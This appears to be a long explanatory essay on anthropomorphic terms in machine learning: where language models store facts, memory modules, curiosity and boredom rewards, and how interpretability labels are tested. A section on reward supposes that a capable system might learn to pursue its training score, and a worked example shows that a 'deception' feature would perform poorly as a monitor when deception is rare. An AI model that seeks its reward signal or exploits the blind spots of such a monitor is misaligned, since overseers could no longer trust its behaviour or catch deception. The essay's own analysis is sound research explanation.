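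Tracing might still help with tasks other than inserting a false answer, so they also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is nearly the situation tracing creates. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, and that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

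In their view, tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network on the way to an answer, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Neither place has to be where the fact is located.

Later work has mostly made it harder to defend the idea that a fact is stored in one place. In GPT2-XL, Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. They also edited the model to give Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany. Before the edit, words associated with South Africa first appeared among the model's top ten candidates at layer 39. After it, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit evidently added a new route to an answer rather than rewriting the old one. Benz and colleagues picked these few cases by hand to demonstrate a software tool, so they don't show how common either effect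 is.

After another of their edits, the model placed China in Antarctica, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, was 50 times higher. Earlier researchers had found that ROME is prone to this failure when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The failure may come from the editing formula, but it also shows how much else depends on the same parameters. *Moir* (2026) makes this point about the layers that tracing selects, whose weights "do not store facts in isolation" because they also serve abilities such as coding and mathematics. It also reports that, among the models compared, factual recall is most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo2.

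Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the logic of such experiments on a different behaviour, truthful answers. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as where it represents truthfulness. Wang and Veitch found the best possible edit for those heads, and it worked about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. But the best edits for 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did edits to five of the 24 single heads they tried. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited part of the model, though truthfulness may be organised differently from a fact about Seattle.

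However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing and editing tests pointed to the same region, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject (the end of "Space Needle", for example). This is compatible with the work of Hase and colleagues, who accept that this region matters for recalling facts on average but found that tracing couldn't tell them where to edit a particular fact. Nearly all this work uses short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) warns that the patterns may not hold for other things a network learns.

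It is reasonable to say that a model's parameters store facts, if this means that the model can produce them without finding them in its input. The evidence doesn't support the idea that each fact is stored in its own place in the parameters.

### Modules built to be memories

Designers can also add a part whose job is to store things. Titans, the design by Behrouz and colleagues, has a small neural network inside the larger one, and its parameters keep changing while the model processes a text. For each token, the module receives a key k and a value v and should learn to output v when given k. Its error is the squared difference between its output and v. The update is

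M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

where M stands for the module's parameters. S_t moves them in the direction that reduces the error, and also includes a fraction of the previous step's change.

Suppose the module has a single parameter, 2, and outputs this parameter times the key. If the key is 1 and the value is 5, the output is 2, the squared error is 9 and its gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter rises to 2.6. If the value had been 2.1, the gradient would have been −0.2 and the parameter would have risen to 2.02. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. The formula shares this property, since a value further from the module's output changes the parameters more. But random noise would also produce large gradients, whether or not it was worth storing.

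The number α_t sets how much of the memory to erase, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). This fits the word "forgetting" better than the LSTM's convention, which is the reverse, but a "forgetting" value of 0.9 now erases most of the memory, whereas in an LSTM it keeps most of it.

Behrouz and colleagues call this module long-term memory, although what it holds comes from the text the model is processing. Titans also has a "persistent memory", a set of learned vectors placed before every text. These vectors stay fixed while the model is in use, so they store nothing from the text it processes. Behrouz and colleagues report better results than other recurrent designs, but *Titans Revisited* (2025) says that missing code and several unclear design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

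*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a lookup table called Engram, after the neuroscientific term for the physical trace of a memory in the brain. At each position, a fixed rule converts the last two and the last three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into row numbers, and the model reads learned vectors from those rows. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram uses several rules in parallel, and a gate scales down the vectors when they don't fit the context. Training sets the vectors in the table, which don't change when the model is used.

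If Engram is a memory, it should help most with remembering facts. Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the Engram table.

| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
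| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The gains on the two sets of factual questions were smaller than the gain in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues think this is because ordinary transformers have no built-in lookup and must "simulate retrieval through computation". In an example they take from earlier research, a model needed six layers to get from "Wales", the country, to "Diana, Princess of Wales". A table that supplies common phrases early frees later layers for other work.

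When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but caution that the model had never run without it during training, so switching it off may disrupt other parts. The comparison model, which had no table, answered almost as many factual questions, so it must have held similar knowledge elsewhere. Where a network stores facts therefore seems to depend on which parts were available during training.

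### Comparison with human memory

| What people call memory | What it holds | When the contents change | How they are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell state | A fixed number of values | At every token | Gates below 1 shrink them |
| Context window | Keys and values for each token | When a token arrives | The software drops them |
| Trained parameters | The combined effect of all training | During training or editing | Further training changes them |
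| Titans' long-term module | Parameters of a small network | While processing a text | Decay and later updates |
| Engram's table | Vectors for short phrases | During training | Further training changes them |

Humans also have several kinds of memory. Behrouz and colleagues cite psychologists who describe human memory as a confederation of systems, such as short-term, working and long-term memory. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, of events you have lived through, from semantic memory, of general knowledge. You may remember a trip to Paris, but you probably know that Paris is in France without remembering when you learned it.

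A model's parameters resemble semantic memory more than episodic memory. GPT-J can complete a sentence about the Space Needle, but it has no record of which training texts mentioned it. The context window is somewhat like episodic memory, because it holds a particular conversation in order. But it holds the conversation as tokens, and when the software discards them, nothing passes into the parameters, whereas a person's memory of yesterday's events can become general knowledge.

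People also tend to reconstruct the past when they remember it. In experiments Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, English readers retold an unfamiliar Native American story and changed details that didn't fit their expectations. A network's parameters are similar in one respect, since the layers in Geva and colleagues' study built most predictions from hundreds of small contributions. A model can therefore combine familiar patterns into a plausible but false statement. The context window keeps the original words available to the model exactly, so reconstruction is part of the positive analogy for the parameters but part of the negative analogy for the context window.

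### "Memorization" for engineers and lawyers

The related word "memorization" has a narrower technical sense. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* uses it to mean, roughly, that a model has encoded details of its training data so that it can generate output closely resembling that data. People outside the field sometimes say that an image model has "memorized" an artist's style, but imitating the style in new pictures, without reproducing any picture from the training data, wouldn't be memorization by the technical measures.

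The everyday word "memorize" also implies intention. An actor memorizes a script on purpose but may remember an advertising jingle without trying to. The workshop report points out that this distinction doesn't apply to models, because training treats the examples a model ends up memorizing the same way as the rest. Saying that a model memorized a particular text therefore doesn't mean that a developer, or the model, set out to keep it.

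"Memorization" is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for copyright. Some specialists use "regurgitation" for producing a training text and "memorization" for containing a perfect copy of it, whether or not the model ever outputs it, but most people use the two words interchangeably. Two courts have since had to decide when a model contains a copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it did not store or reproduce them. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled in GEMA v OpenAI that song lyrics memorized in the parameters of OpenAI's models counted as reproductions.

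These were first-instance rulings under different laws and on different evidence. In the Munich case, simple prompts had made the chatbot output the lyrics, and the court inferred that the models contained them. That is close to the engineers' definition, which depends on what a model can produce and doesn't require anyone to find the text inside it. The editing experiments suggest that testing a model's output is more practical than searching its parameters. Researchers have trouble finding one place where a network stores the Eiffel Tower's location, so a search is unlikely to settle whether the parameters contain a song.

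## Is an agent trained with a "curiosity" or "boredom" signal curious or bored?

Attention layers and memory cells are parts of a network, but "curiosity" and "boredom" usually refer to training signals, which the designer can switch off once training ends. Whether the agent is curious may therefore depend on whether it is still being trained.

An agent's policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. If a game gives a point only for reaching a distant room, an agent that starts by acting at random may never get there, and so may never receive a reward to learn from.

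Designers can get around this by adding a reward that doesn't depend on the game's score. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) compares this with the psychologists' distinction between working for a prize and doing something for its own sake. The learning procedure works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so the designer only has to define the extra one. Researchers call it intrinsic reward, and some of its best-known forms are called "curiosity".

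### What Schmidhuber rewarded

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed a system with a controller that acts and a world model that predicts what will happen next. The controller receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The world model learns from its mistakes, so its predictions in a given situation usually improve and the reward there shrinks. Training then steers the controller towards less predictable situations, and Schmidhuber said the controller had become "bored" with the old one.

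In Schmidhuber's system, "boredom" describes how the controller's behaviour changes after a reward has run out, and no part of the system computes it. Barto quotes Schmidhuber's remark that the mechanism for normal goal-directed learning also implements curiosity and boredom, without any need for a separate system.

The scheme fails where the world is random, because the error there never goes away. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber therefore rewarded improvement instead of error. He added a "confidence module" that learns how large an error to expect in each situation. The controller receives reward when the expected error falls. He defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment", but the formula contains only the improvement, so the definition replaces one borrowed word, "curiosity", with another, "desire".

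Schmidhuber tested the second version in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. The world model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the controller explored at random. The reward was therefore useful, but the test didn't include a controller rewarded for error, so it couldn't show how much the change of formula had helped.

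### A coin-flip screen and a corridor

Suppose a screen shows the result of a coin flip at each step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25. A nearby corridor has a light that is always on, which counts as 1. The world model starts by predicting 0.5 there too, but over five visits its predictions rise to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The progress reward for each visit is how much that visit reduces the error.

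| Visit | Error reward, screen | Error reward, corridor | Progress reward, screen | Progress reward, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on error reward earns 1.25 from five visits to the screen and 0.46 from the corridor, and the gap grows with every further visit, so it will learn to stay at the screen. An agent trained on progress reward earns 0.25 from the corridor and nothing from the screen, so its reward favors the corridor until the light is predictable and neither place afterwards.

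Progress is harder to measure than it appears in the table. If the screen shows heads and the world model then raises its predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16. This looks like progress, but the next flip is as unpredictable as before, so the measure has to average over many flips. Schmidhuber's confidence module did this by learning slowly, but in 2017 other researchers still saw no practical way to measure progress in systems that learn from images.

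The two formulas also give "boredom" different meanings. Under error reward, only predictable things become boring. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a later statement of the theory behind progress reward, also counts white noise as boring, like a dark room, because an observer can't learn to predict either any better. So an agent rewarded for error could watch the coin-flip screen indefinitely, while one rewarded for progress could leave at once.

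### The noisy TV in experiments

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, returned to rewarding prediction error but tried to remove the irrelevant errors. They gave two examples of what causes such errors, a television showing white noise and leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that had to predict every pixel would remain "curious" about the leaves, although they have no effect on it.

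Their solution was to predict a summary of the picture instead of its pixels. One network receives the pictures from before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took. To do this, it only needs to represent things that the agent's actions change, so it has no incentive to represent the leaves. A second network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. The curiosity reward is

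r = (η / 2) ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖²

where η is a number that sets the size of the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional, nine-room maze based on the game Doom. The maze's only reward was 1 for finding a vest, and the shortest route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. They report that agents with the curiosity reward needed far fewer steps of experience to reach the goal than agents without it. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity reward alone got through a large part of the first level.

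In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested error reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They didn't give the agents the score or tell them when a game had ended. The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the kind of summary that Pathak and colleagues used, and in 70% when the summaries came from an untrained network with random parameters.

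In Breakout, knocking out more bricks with the ball produces less familiar patterns, and losing sends the agent back to a wall it can already predict. The agent therefore learned to stay alive and score points without being rewarded for either. Burda and colleagues suggest that exploring often raises the score because game designers are good at guiding players from one new thing to the next. But in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the "curious" agent did worse than random play.

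Burda and colleagues also put a television in a maze and gave the agent control of it. This defeats the solution from 2017 because changing the channel is an action and the random picture that follows is its result, so the summary can now include the noise. They point out that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes agents trained on prediction error as getting stuck at such a television indefinitely.

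Researchers have proposed several further solutions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of the error is due to chance. It also describes random network distillation, in which one network predicts the output of a second, fixed network for the current picture. That output depends only on the current picture, so it doesn't matter how unpredictable the next one is. But a screen with many random pixels almost never shows the same picture twice, so its pictures may keep producing errors because they are new.

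The problem was still a standard test in 2026. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares both of Schmidhuber's rewards with newer ones in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each show 200 random black or white pixels that change on every visit. The best prediction for each pixel has a squared error of 0.25, as with the coin, so even a perfect world model has a total error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07, in each of these cells. The test measures how well the world model learns the other 450 cells.

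The word "curiosity" suggests that an agent will look for things it can learn and move on once it has learned them. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors does this when the errors shrink with practice, as they do in much of a typical video game. When the errors don't shrink, the agent tends to keep returning to whatever causes them, even though it isn't learning to predict it.

### A "boredom-enabled" agent

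Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, gave boredom a formula of its own. Their agent has two predictors. The first knows which action the agent has chosen and predicts the result. The second has to predict the result without knowing the action, so it learns what usually happens in each situation. They compare the pair to a child throwing a ball and a dog guessing where it will land. "Boredom" is the process by which the second predictor catches up with the first, as the dog gets used to the child's throws. The reward is

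D(before) − D(after)

where D measures how far apart the two predictions are before and after the second predictor has learned from an experience. When it has nothing more to learn, the reward falls to zero and the agent has to try new actions to earn more.

Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where one point attracted the agent and others repelled it. Each agent moved around for 30,000 steps, and its first predictor then trained for another 30,000 steps on the collected experience. The team ran each version 128 times and measured the first predictor's error on a separate set of examples that covered the world evenly.

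| Source of the reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| "Boredom" formula | 1.24% |
| Fall in the first predictor's error | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied at random from "boredom" agents | 1.30% |
| Random numbers averaging zero | 1.63% |
| No reward, random actions | 22.15% |

The "boredom" agents did best, and their lead over the next two versions is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about 0.05 percentage points. The agents with copied rewards did almost as well, even though they lacked the network that estimates future reward. Whatever they had just done, they received the rewards that "boredom" agents had earned at the same point in training. Even using random numbers as rewards removed most of the error, probably because the agents without any reward got caught at the attracting point. So most of the improvement over random actions doesn't depend on a signal that tracks what has become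 familiar.

Yu and colleagues' name for the second version, "predictive error-driven", is also misleading, because they rewarded it for a fall in error, as in Schmidhuber's second proposal. The agent's world had no randomness, so the experiment doesn't show how boredom would affect an agent in front of a noisy television.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Some researchers now use the word "curiosity" for a signal in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example to a mathematics problem. Training often settles too early on a narrow range of responses. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by adding two bonuses that they say draw on the model's "own intrinsic sense of curiosity".

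The first bonus is based on the perplexity of the model's response, which is high if the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it produced. The perplexity is 2 if each token had a probability of 0.5, and 4 if each had a probability of 0.25. The second bonus grows with the differences between several estimates of how much reward to expect. Dai and colleagues show mathematically that the first bonus penalizes confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers, and they connect the second with older methods that reward an agent for visiting rarely seen states.

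These are sensible reasons to expect better exploration, but they don't show that the model has a sense of anything. The first bonus also measures something different from Schmidhuber's reward. His controller earned reward when the world differed from the prediction, whereas this model earns it for writing something it was unlikely to write. An unlikely response may contain a new idea or may be garbled, which is one reason to also keep the reward for correct answers.

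### The signal and the trained network

Pathak and colleagues divide their agent into a reward generator and a policy. If the generator counts as part of the agent, something inside the agent responds to surprise during training. But if the designers freeze the parameters and delete the generator, the policy still turns pictures into actions. It might walk down a corridor for the thousandth time exactly as it did the first time, because nothing records that the corridor has become predictable.

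Pathak and colleagues found that agents trained on curiosity reward alone learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and did the same on a new map. This skill is useful for exploring, but an agent doesn't have to be curious to use it. Similarly, training a network with a reward called "boredom" doesn't require the trained network to be bored.

Training could still produce such a state. The policy in those experiments included an LSTM, which can carry information from one step to the next. A policy that kept track of the rooms it had visited and headed for the others might earn more curiosity reward, in which case training would favour it. The network would have learned this state without the reward formula specifying it, so researchers would have to examine the network to find it.

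An experiment with rats shows what evidence for an internal state such as boredom would look like. Barto describes how Mollenauer (1971) trained hungry rats to run along an alley for food, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. These rats ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding, so their internal state affected their behaviour without further training. One could similarly freeze an agent's parameters, let it explore one of two equally complicated rooms, and see whether it then spends more time in the other. If it does, one could then look for activations that track familiarity and change them.

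Other designs contain more obvious candidates for a curiosity-like state. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues trained a "self-model" to track the errors of an agent's world model, so a learned part of the agent represents where its predictions are poor. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses "curiosity" for a trigger that makes a phone-operating agent look up information when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app. This trigger has little to do with training, but it responds to missing knowledge while the agent is working and leads the agent to fill the gap, so it functions more like curiosity than many curiosity rewards do.

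### Does a trained agent seek reward?

The word "reward" raises the same problem, because people usually want rewards. Barto prefers "reward signal". He notes that neuroscientists use "reward" for objects or events that make us come back for more, such as food, and "reward signal" for the brain activity these produce. The number called a reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to the brain activity.

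Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who includes "reward" in a longer list of misleading terms, objects to the idea that the trained system is after this number. In his view, reward optimizes the network, but the network probably won't optimize reward. A common training rule shows what he means:

change in parameters = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. If the agent turned left and R was 1, the rule makes turning left more likely. If R was 2, the change is twice as large. The update uses R, but the network need never receive it as an input or represent it.

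An agent that has learned to reach the vest in the Doom maze might be heading for the vest, for a certain wall texture near it, or for whatever produces reward. All three would lead to the same behaviour in training, so we can't tell which one it learned from the fact that it was rewarded for reaching the vest. Researchers could find out by moving the vest or changing what produces the reward.

Critics reply that this depends on the algorithm. Schmidhuber's second system used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and trains the controller to choose the action with the highest estimate. Predicted reward therefore affects the controller's choices, but if someone changed the reward and stopped training, the system would keep following its old estimates. A program that plans by calculating the reward of each possible outcome would adapt immediately, so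 it is much more reasonable to say that it seeks reward.

Another reply is that a capable system might learn to pursue reward itself. If it could work out how it was scored in training, aiming for a high score would succeed in almost every task, so training might strengthen that tendency. Turner allows for this by saying "probably". Both sides can accept that receiving reward in training isn't enough to show what a system seeks, but they disagree about how often reward-seeking will develop.

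In his textbook-style account, Barto says that the agent's objective is to maximize the reward it expects. This accurately describes the problem the designer set, but it describes the trained network only if something in the network plays the role of that objective.

### What boredom is like and what it is for

People generally find boredom unpleasant. *Same Same but Different What is Boredom Actually* quotes an ancient complaint that life can seem "not painful but empty", and Tolstoy, who called boredom the "desire for desires". Yu and colleagues cite studies in which people associated boredom with negative feelings. The physiological evidence is mixed, since some studies found a faster heart rate in bored people and others link boredom with low arousal.

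Nothing in the formula for a boredom signal corresponds to this unpleasantness. Even a low or negative reward doesn't, because the choice of zero is arbitrary in a task that never ends. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the earlier example gives −0.75 for the screen and −1 for the familiar corridor. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The sign matters only if the agent can end the task, because an agent that receives only negative rewards does best by finishing quickly. The formula therefore gives no reason to think that the agent suffers, though we can't tell from it what a trained network might feel.

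The comparison works better for what boredom does. Yu and colleagues discuss a theory that boredom signals that a person's mental effort would be better spent on something else, and they suggest boredom leads people to explore when they are free to change tasks. In one study they cite, participants who reported boredom but weren't allowed to stop writing an essay got low marks for creative writing. A fading reward also moves an agent on to something new during training, so boredom and the reward signal share this function. But the fading reward does this by changing the agent's parameters, whereas a bored person can just leave the task.

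Psychologists also disagree about how boredom and curiosity are related. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024), a review that compares them to hunger and appetite, discusses whether they are opposite ends of one mechanism or distinct states that can occur together. Someone in a waiting room may be bored without being curious about anything. This can't happen in Schmidhuber's systems, because he uses "boredom" to mean the effect of a low curiosity reward.

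## How do researchers check the name they give to a learned part?

If researchers found activations that track what has become familiar to an agent, they would still have to name those activations. The name would be a hypothesis based on a sample of inputs, as it is for any learned part, and researchers could test it in several ways.

### How a feature gets its label

The simplest thing to label is a single neuron. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite another network's activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the usual formulas:

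h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is an activation vector and h is a longer list of numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is one feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second grows with the total size of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero. Only a few features are then active for any one token, and researchers hope each feature stands for one thing.

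Researchers have to work out what a feature means, because these formulas don't specify it. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), the standard procedure is to collect texts that activate the feature and ask a language model to describe them. Another language model then uses the description to predict whether new texts will activate the feature. Attention heads are usually named by people, who notice a pattern in where a head puts its weight or see what fails when they remove it.

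### The strongest examples can mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 164,000 questions from Quora through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Several asked what a song meant, for example "Angel" by Eric Clapton, so the neuron seemed to respond to songs. They then repeated the search with sentences from Wikipedia, and the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. When they used sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

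The researchers then annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations. The study of feed-forward keys by Geva and colleagues lacked this comparison, which suggests that a pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron is special. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

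Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and have something in common. Quora questions and novels occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each collection come from different parts of the space. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

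The illusion may be weaker for some neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently, and used text from many sources. The strongest examples in each of its sets came from at least two of these sources, but the paper notes that the illusion could still occur.

### Labels written by a language model

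In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6% and tested them more strictly.

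In one study, researchers checked the labels given to neurons by having a language model write words and phrases that fitted each label, then testing whether sentences containing them activated the neuron. They also collected text that did activate each neuron and checked whether the label covered it. The neurons activated on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia.

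The original scores didn't reveal these errors, and their correlation with the results of the stricter test was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain this with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The original score used five of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and five random passages. Random passages hardly ever contain "2001", so the label would probably get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

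They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the labels suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its value with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". For several concepts, they replaced the values of larger and larger groups of neurons. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels generally worked no better than choosing them at random, except for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the layers contained suitable neurons that choosing by label had missed. They never found a task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

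These labels are hard to check partly because their wording is vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against the label "mentions of pizza and related food items".

### A "deception" feature in numbers

Suppose researchers label a feature "deception" and run 10,000 passages through the model. They have already decided which passages are deceptive.

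| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Feature inactive | 280 | 9,520 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

If we treat the feature as a detector of deception, its precision is the share of its activations that occur on deceptive passages, 120 out of 200, or 60%. Its recall is the share of deceptive passages that activate it, 120 out of 400, or 30%. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will activate, which swaps the two figures. The label "deception" predicts activity on all 400 deceptive passages and is right about 120, so its precision is 30% and its recall is 60%. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also treats the label as the predictor. A reader who sees a "precision" figure for a label therefore has to check whether the label or the feature is the predictor.

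The numbers support the claim that the feature has something to do with deception, since 60% of the passages that activate it are deceptive, compared with 4% of all the passages. But the feature misses 280 deceptive passages, so researchers can't rely on it to certify that a passage is honest. The numbers also don't measure whether the model itself is deceiving anyone, since it only reads these passages.

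The 60% precision also depends on how common deception is in the test set. The feature is active on 30% of deceptive passages and 0.83% of the others, so its precision would be 97% if half the passages were deceptive but about 3% if one in a thousand were. Anyone who uses the feature to monitor real conversations, where deception may be rare, could therefore get a precision well below 60%.

A simple count of correct predictions is even less helpful. The label "deception" correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 9,640 of the 10,000 passages, or 96.4%, but always predicting "inactive" would be right 98% of the time. Some tests therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on texts where the feature is active and the success rate on texts where it is inactive. By this measure, the label scores 79%, while always predicting "inactive" scores 50%.

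### Testing the label

The 200 passages that activate the feature do so to different degrees. If the top 20 were all deceptive, anyone who read only those would think the label was perfect, even though only 100 of the other 180 are deceptive. Researchers therefore need to sample the whole range of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron in BERT, then checked whether the frequency of each common word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one collection of text, this would happen by chance for 1.7% of pairs of a neuron and a word, but it happened for 23 to 30%. It happened in all four collections at once for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four. So BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but reading only the top sentences is a poor way to find them.

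The label also has to work on texts that weren't used to choose it. In a typical recent procedure, from *C²R* (2026), a language model writes a label from 15 samples and another model uses it to predict whether the feature will activate on 15 unseen ones. The second model's judgments matched people's in 97.3% of cases, so it is a reasonable substitute for human judges. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests separately for labels that are too broad and too narrow. If a language model writes new examples from a label that is too broad, many of them will not activate the feature. A label that is too narrow will miss texts that are known to activate it.

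The result also depends on which unseen texts are used. A "deception" label would pass easily if the test compared lies with recipes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends "hard negatives", texts that resemble examples of the labelled concept but shouldn't activate the feature. For "deception", these could be truthful news reports about fraud or honest sentences containing the word "secretly". The survey also describes controls that randomise parts of the autoencoder or of the network under study. If labels for the features of a network with random parameters scored just as well, the score would be weak evidence of what the original network had learned.

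These tests show what activates the feature, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can check that by ablation, which means setting the feature to zero. If the model uses the feature to recognise deception, it should get worse at questions like "Is the salesman lying?" and stay about as good at others. Removing an unrelated feature that is equally active shows how much damage any removal would do. If removing the deception feature changes nothing, other features may be doing the same job, which is quite likely when the feature misses 70% of deceptive passages.

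Researchers can also amplify the feature by adding its direction to the activations, then see what the model writes. The faithfulness score in *Semantic Regexes* comes from asking a language model whether the label fits the resulting text. But both a story about a con man and a false answer to a factual question would fit the label "deception". Only the false answer would suggest that the feature makes the model deceive, and even that wouldn't show that the model uses the feature to deceive when researchers don't amplify it. Wang and Veitch's successful edits to random heads illustrate the same problem.

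The survey therefore separates three claims about a feature: that it predicts a concept, that it steers the output towards that concept, and that it takes part in the model's own decision. A feature could pass the tests for one claim and fail the tests for the others.

### Fear and the concept of fear

A label from psychology can also be ambiguous between a concept and a state. A feature labelled "fear" might be active on horror stories, on a definition of "phobia" and on the French word "peur". It would then represent the concept of fear, which a model needs in order to write about frightened people. In an animal, a threat to the animal itself triggers a state of fear, which makes it stop feeding and look for a way out. This state doesn't require the concept, and a person can read about fear without being afraid.

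To find out whether a feature works like fear, researchers would have to test it in situations where no text mentions fear but something threatens the model's goal. They would then amplify or remove the feature and see whether the model makes different choices, such as giving up a risky plan. A change in how often it writes "afraid" wouldn't be enough. A positive result would show that the feature functions similarly to fear, but would leave open whether the model feels anything.

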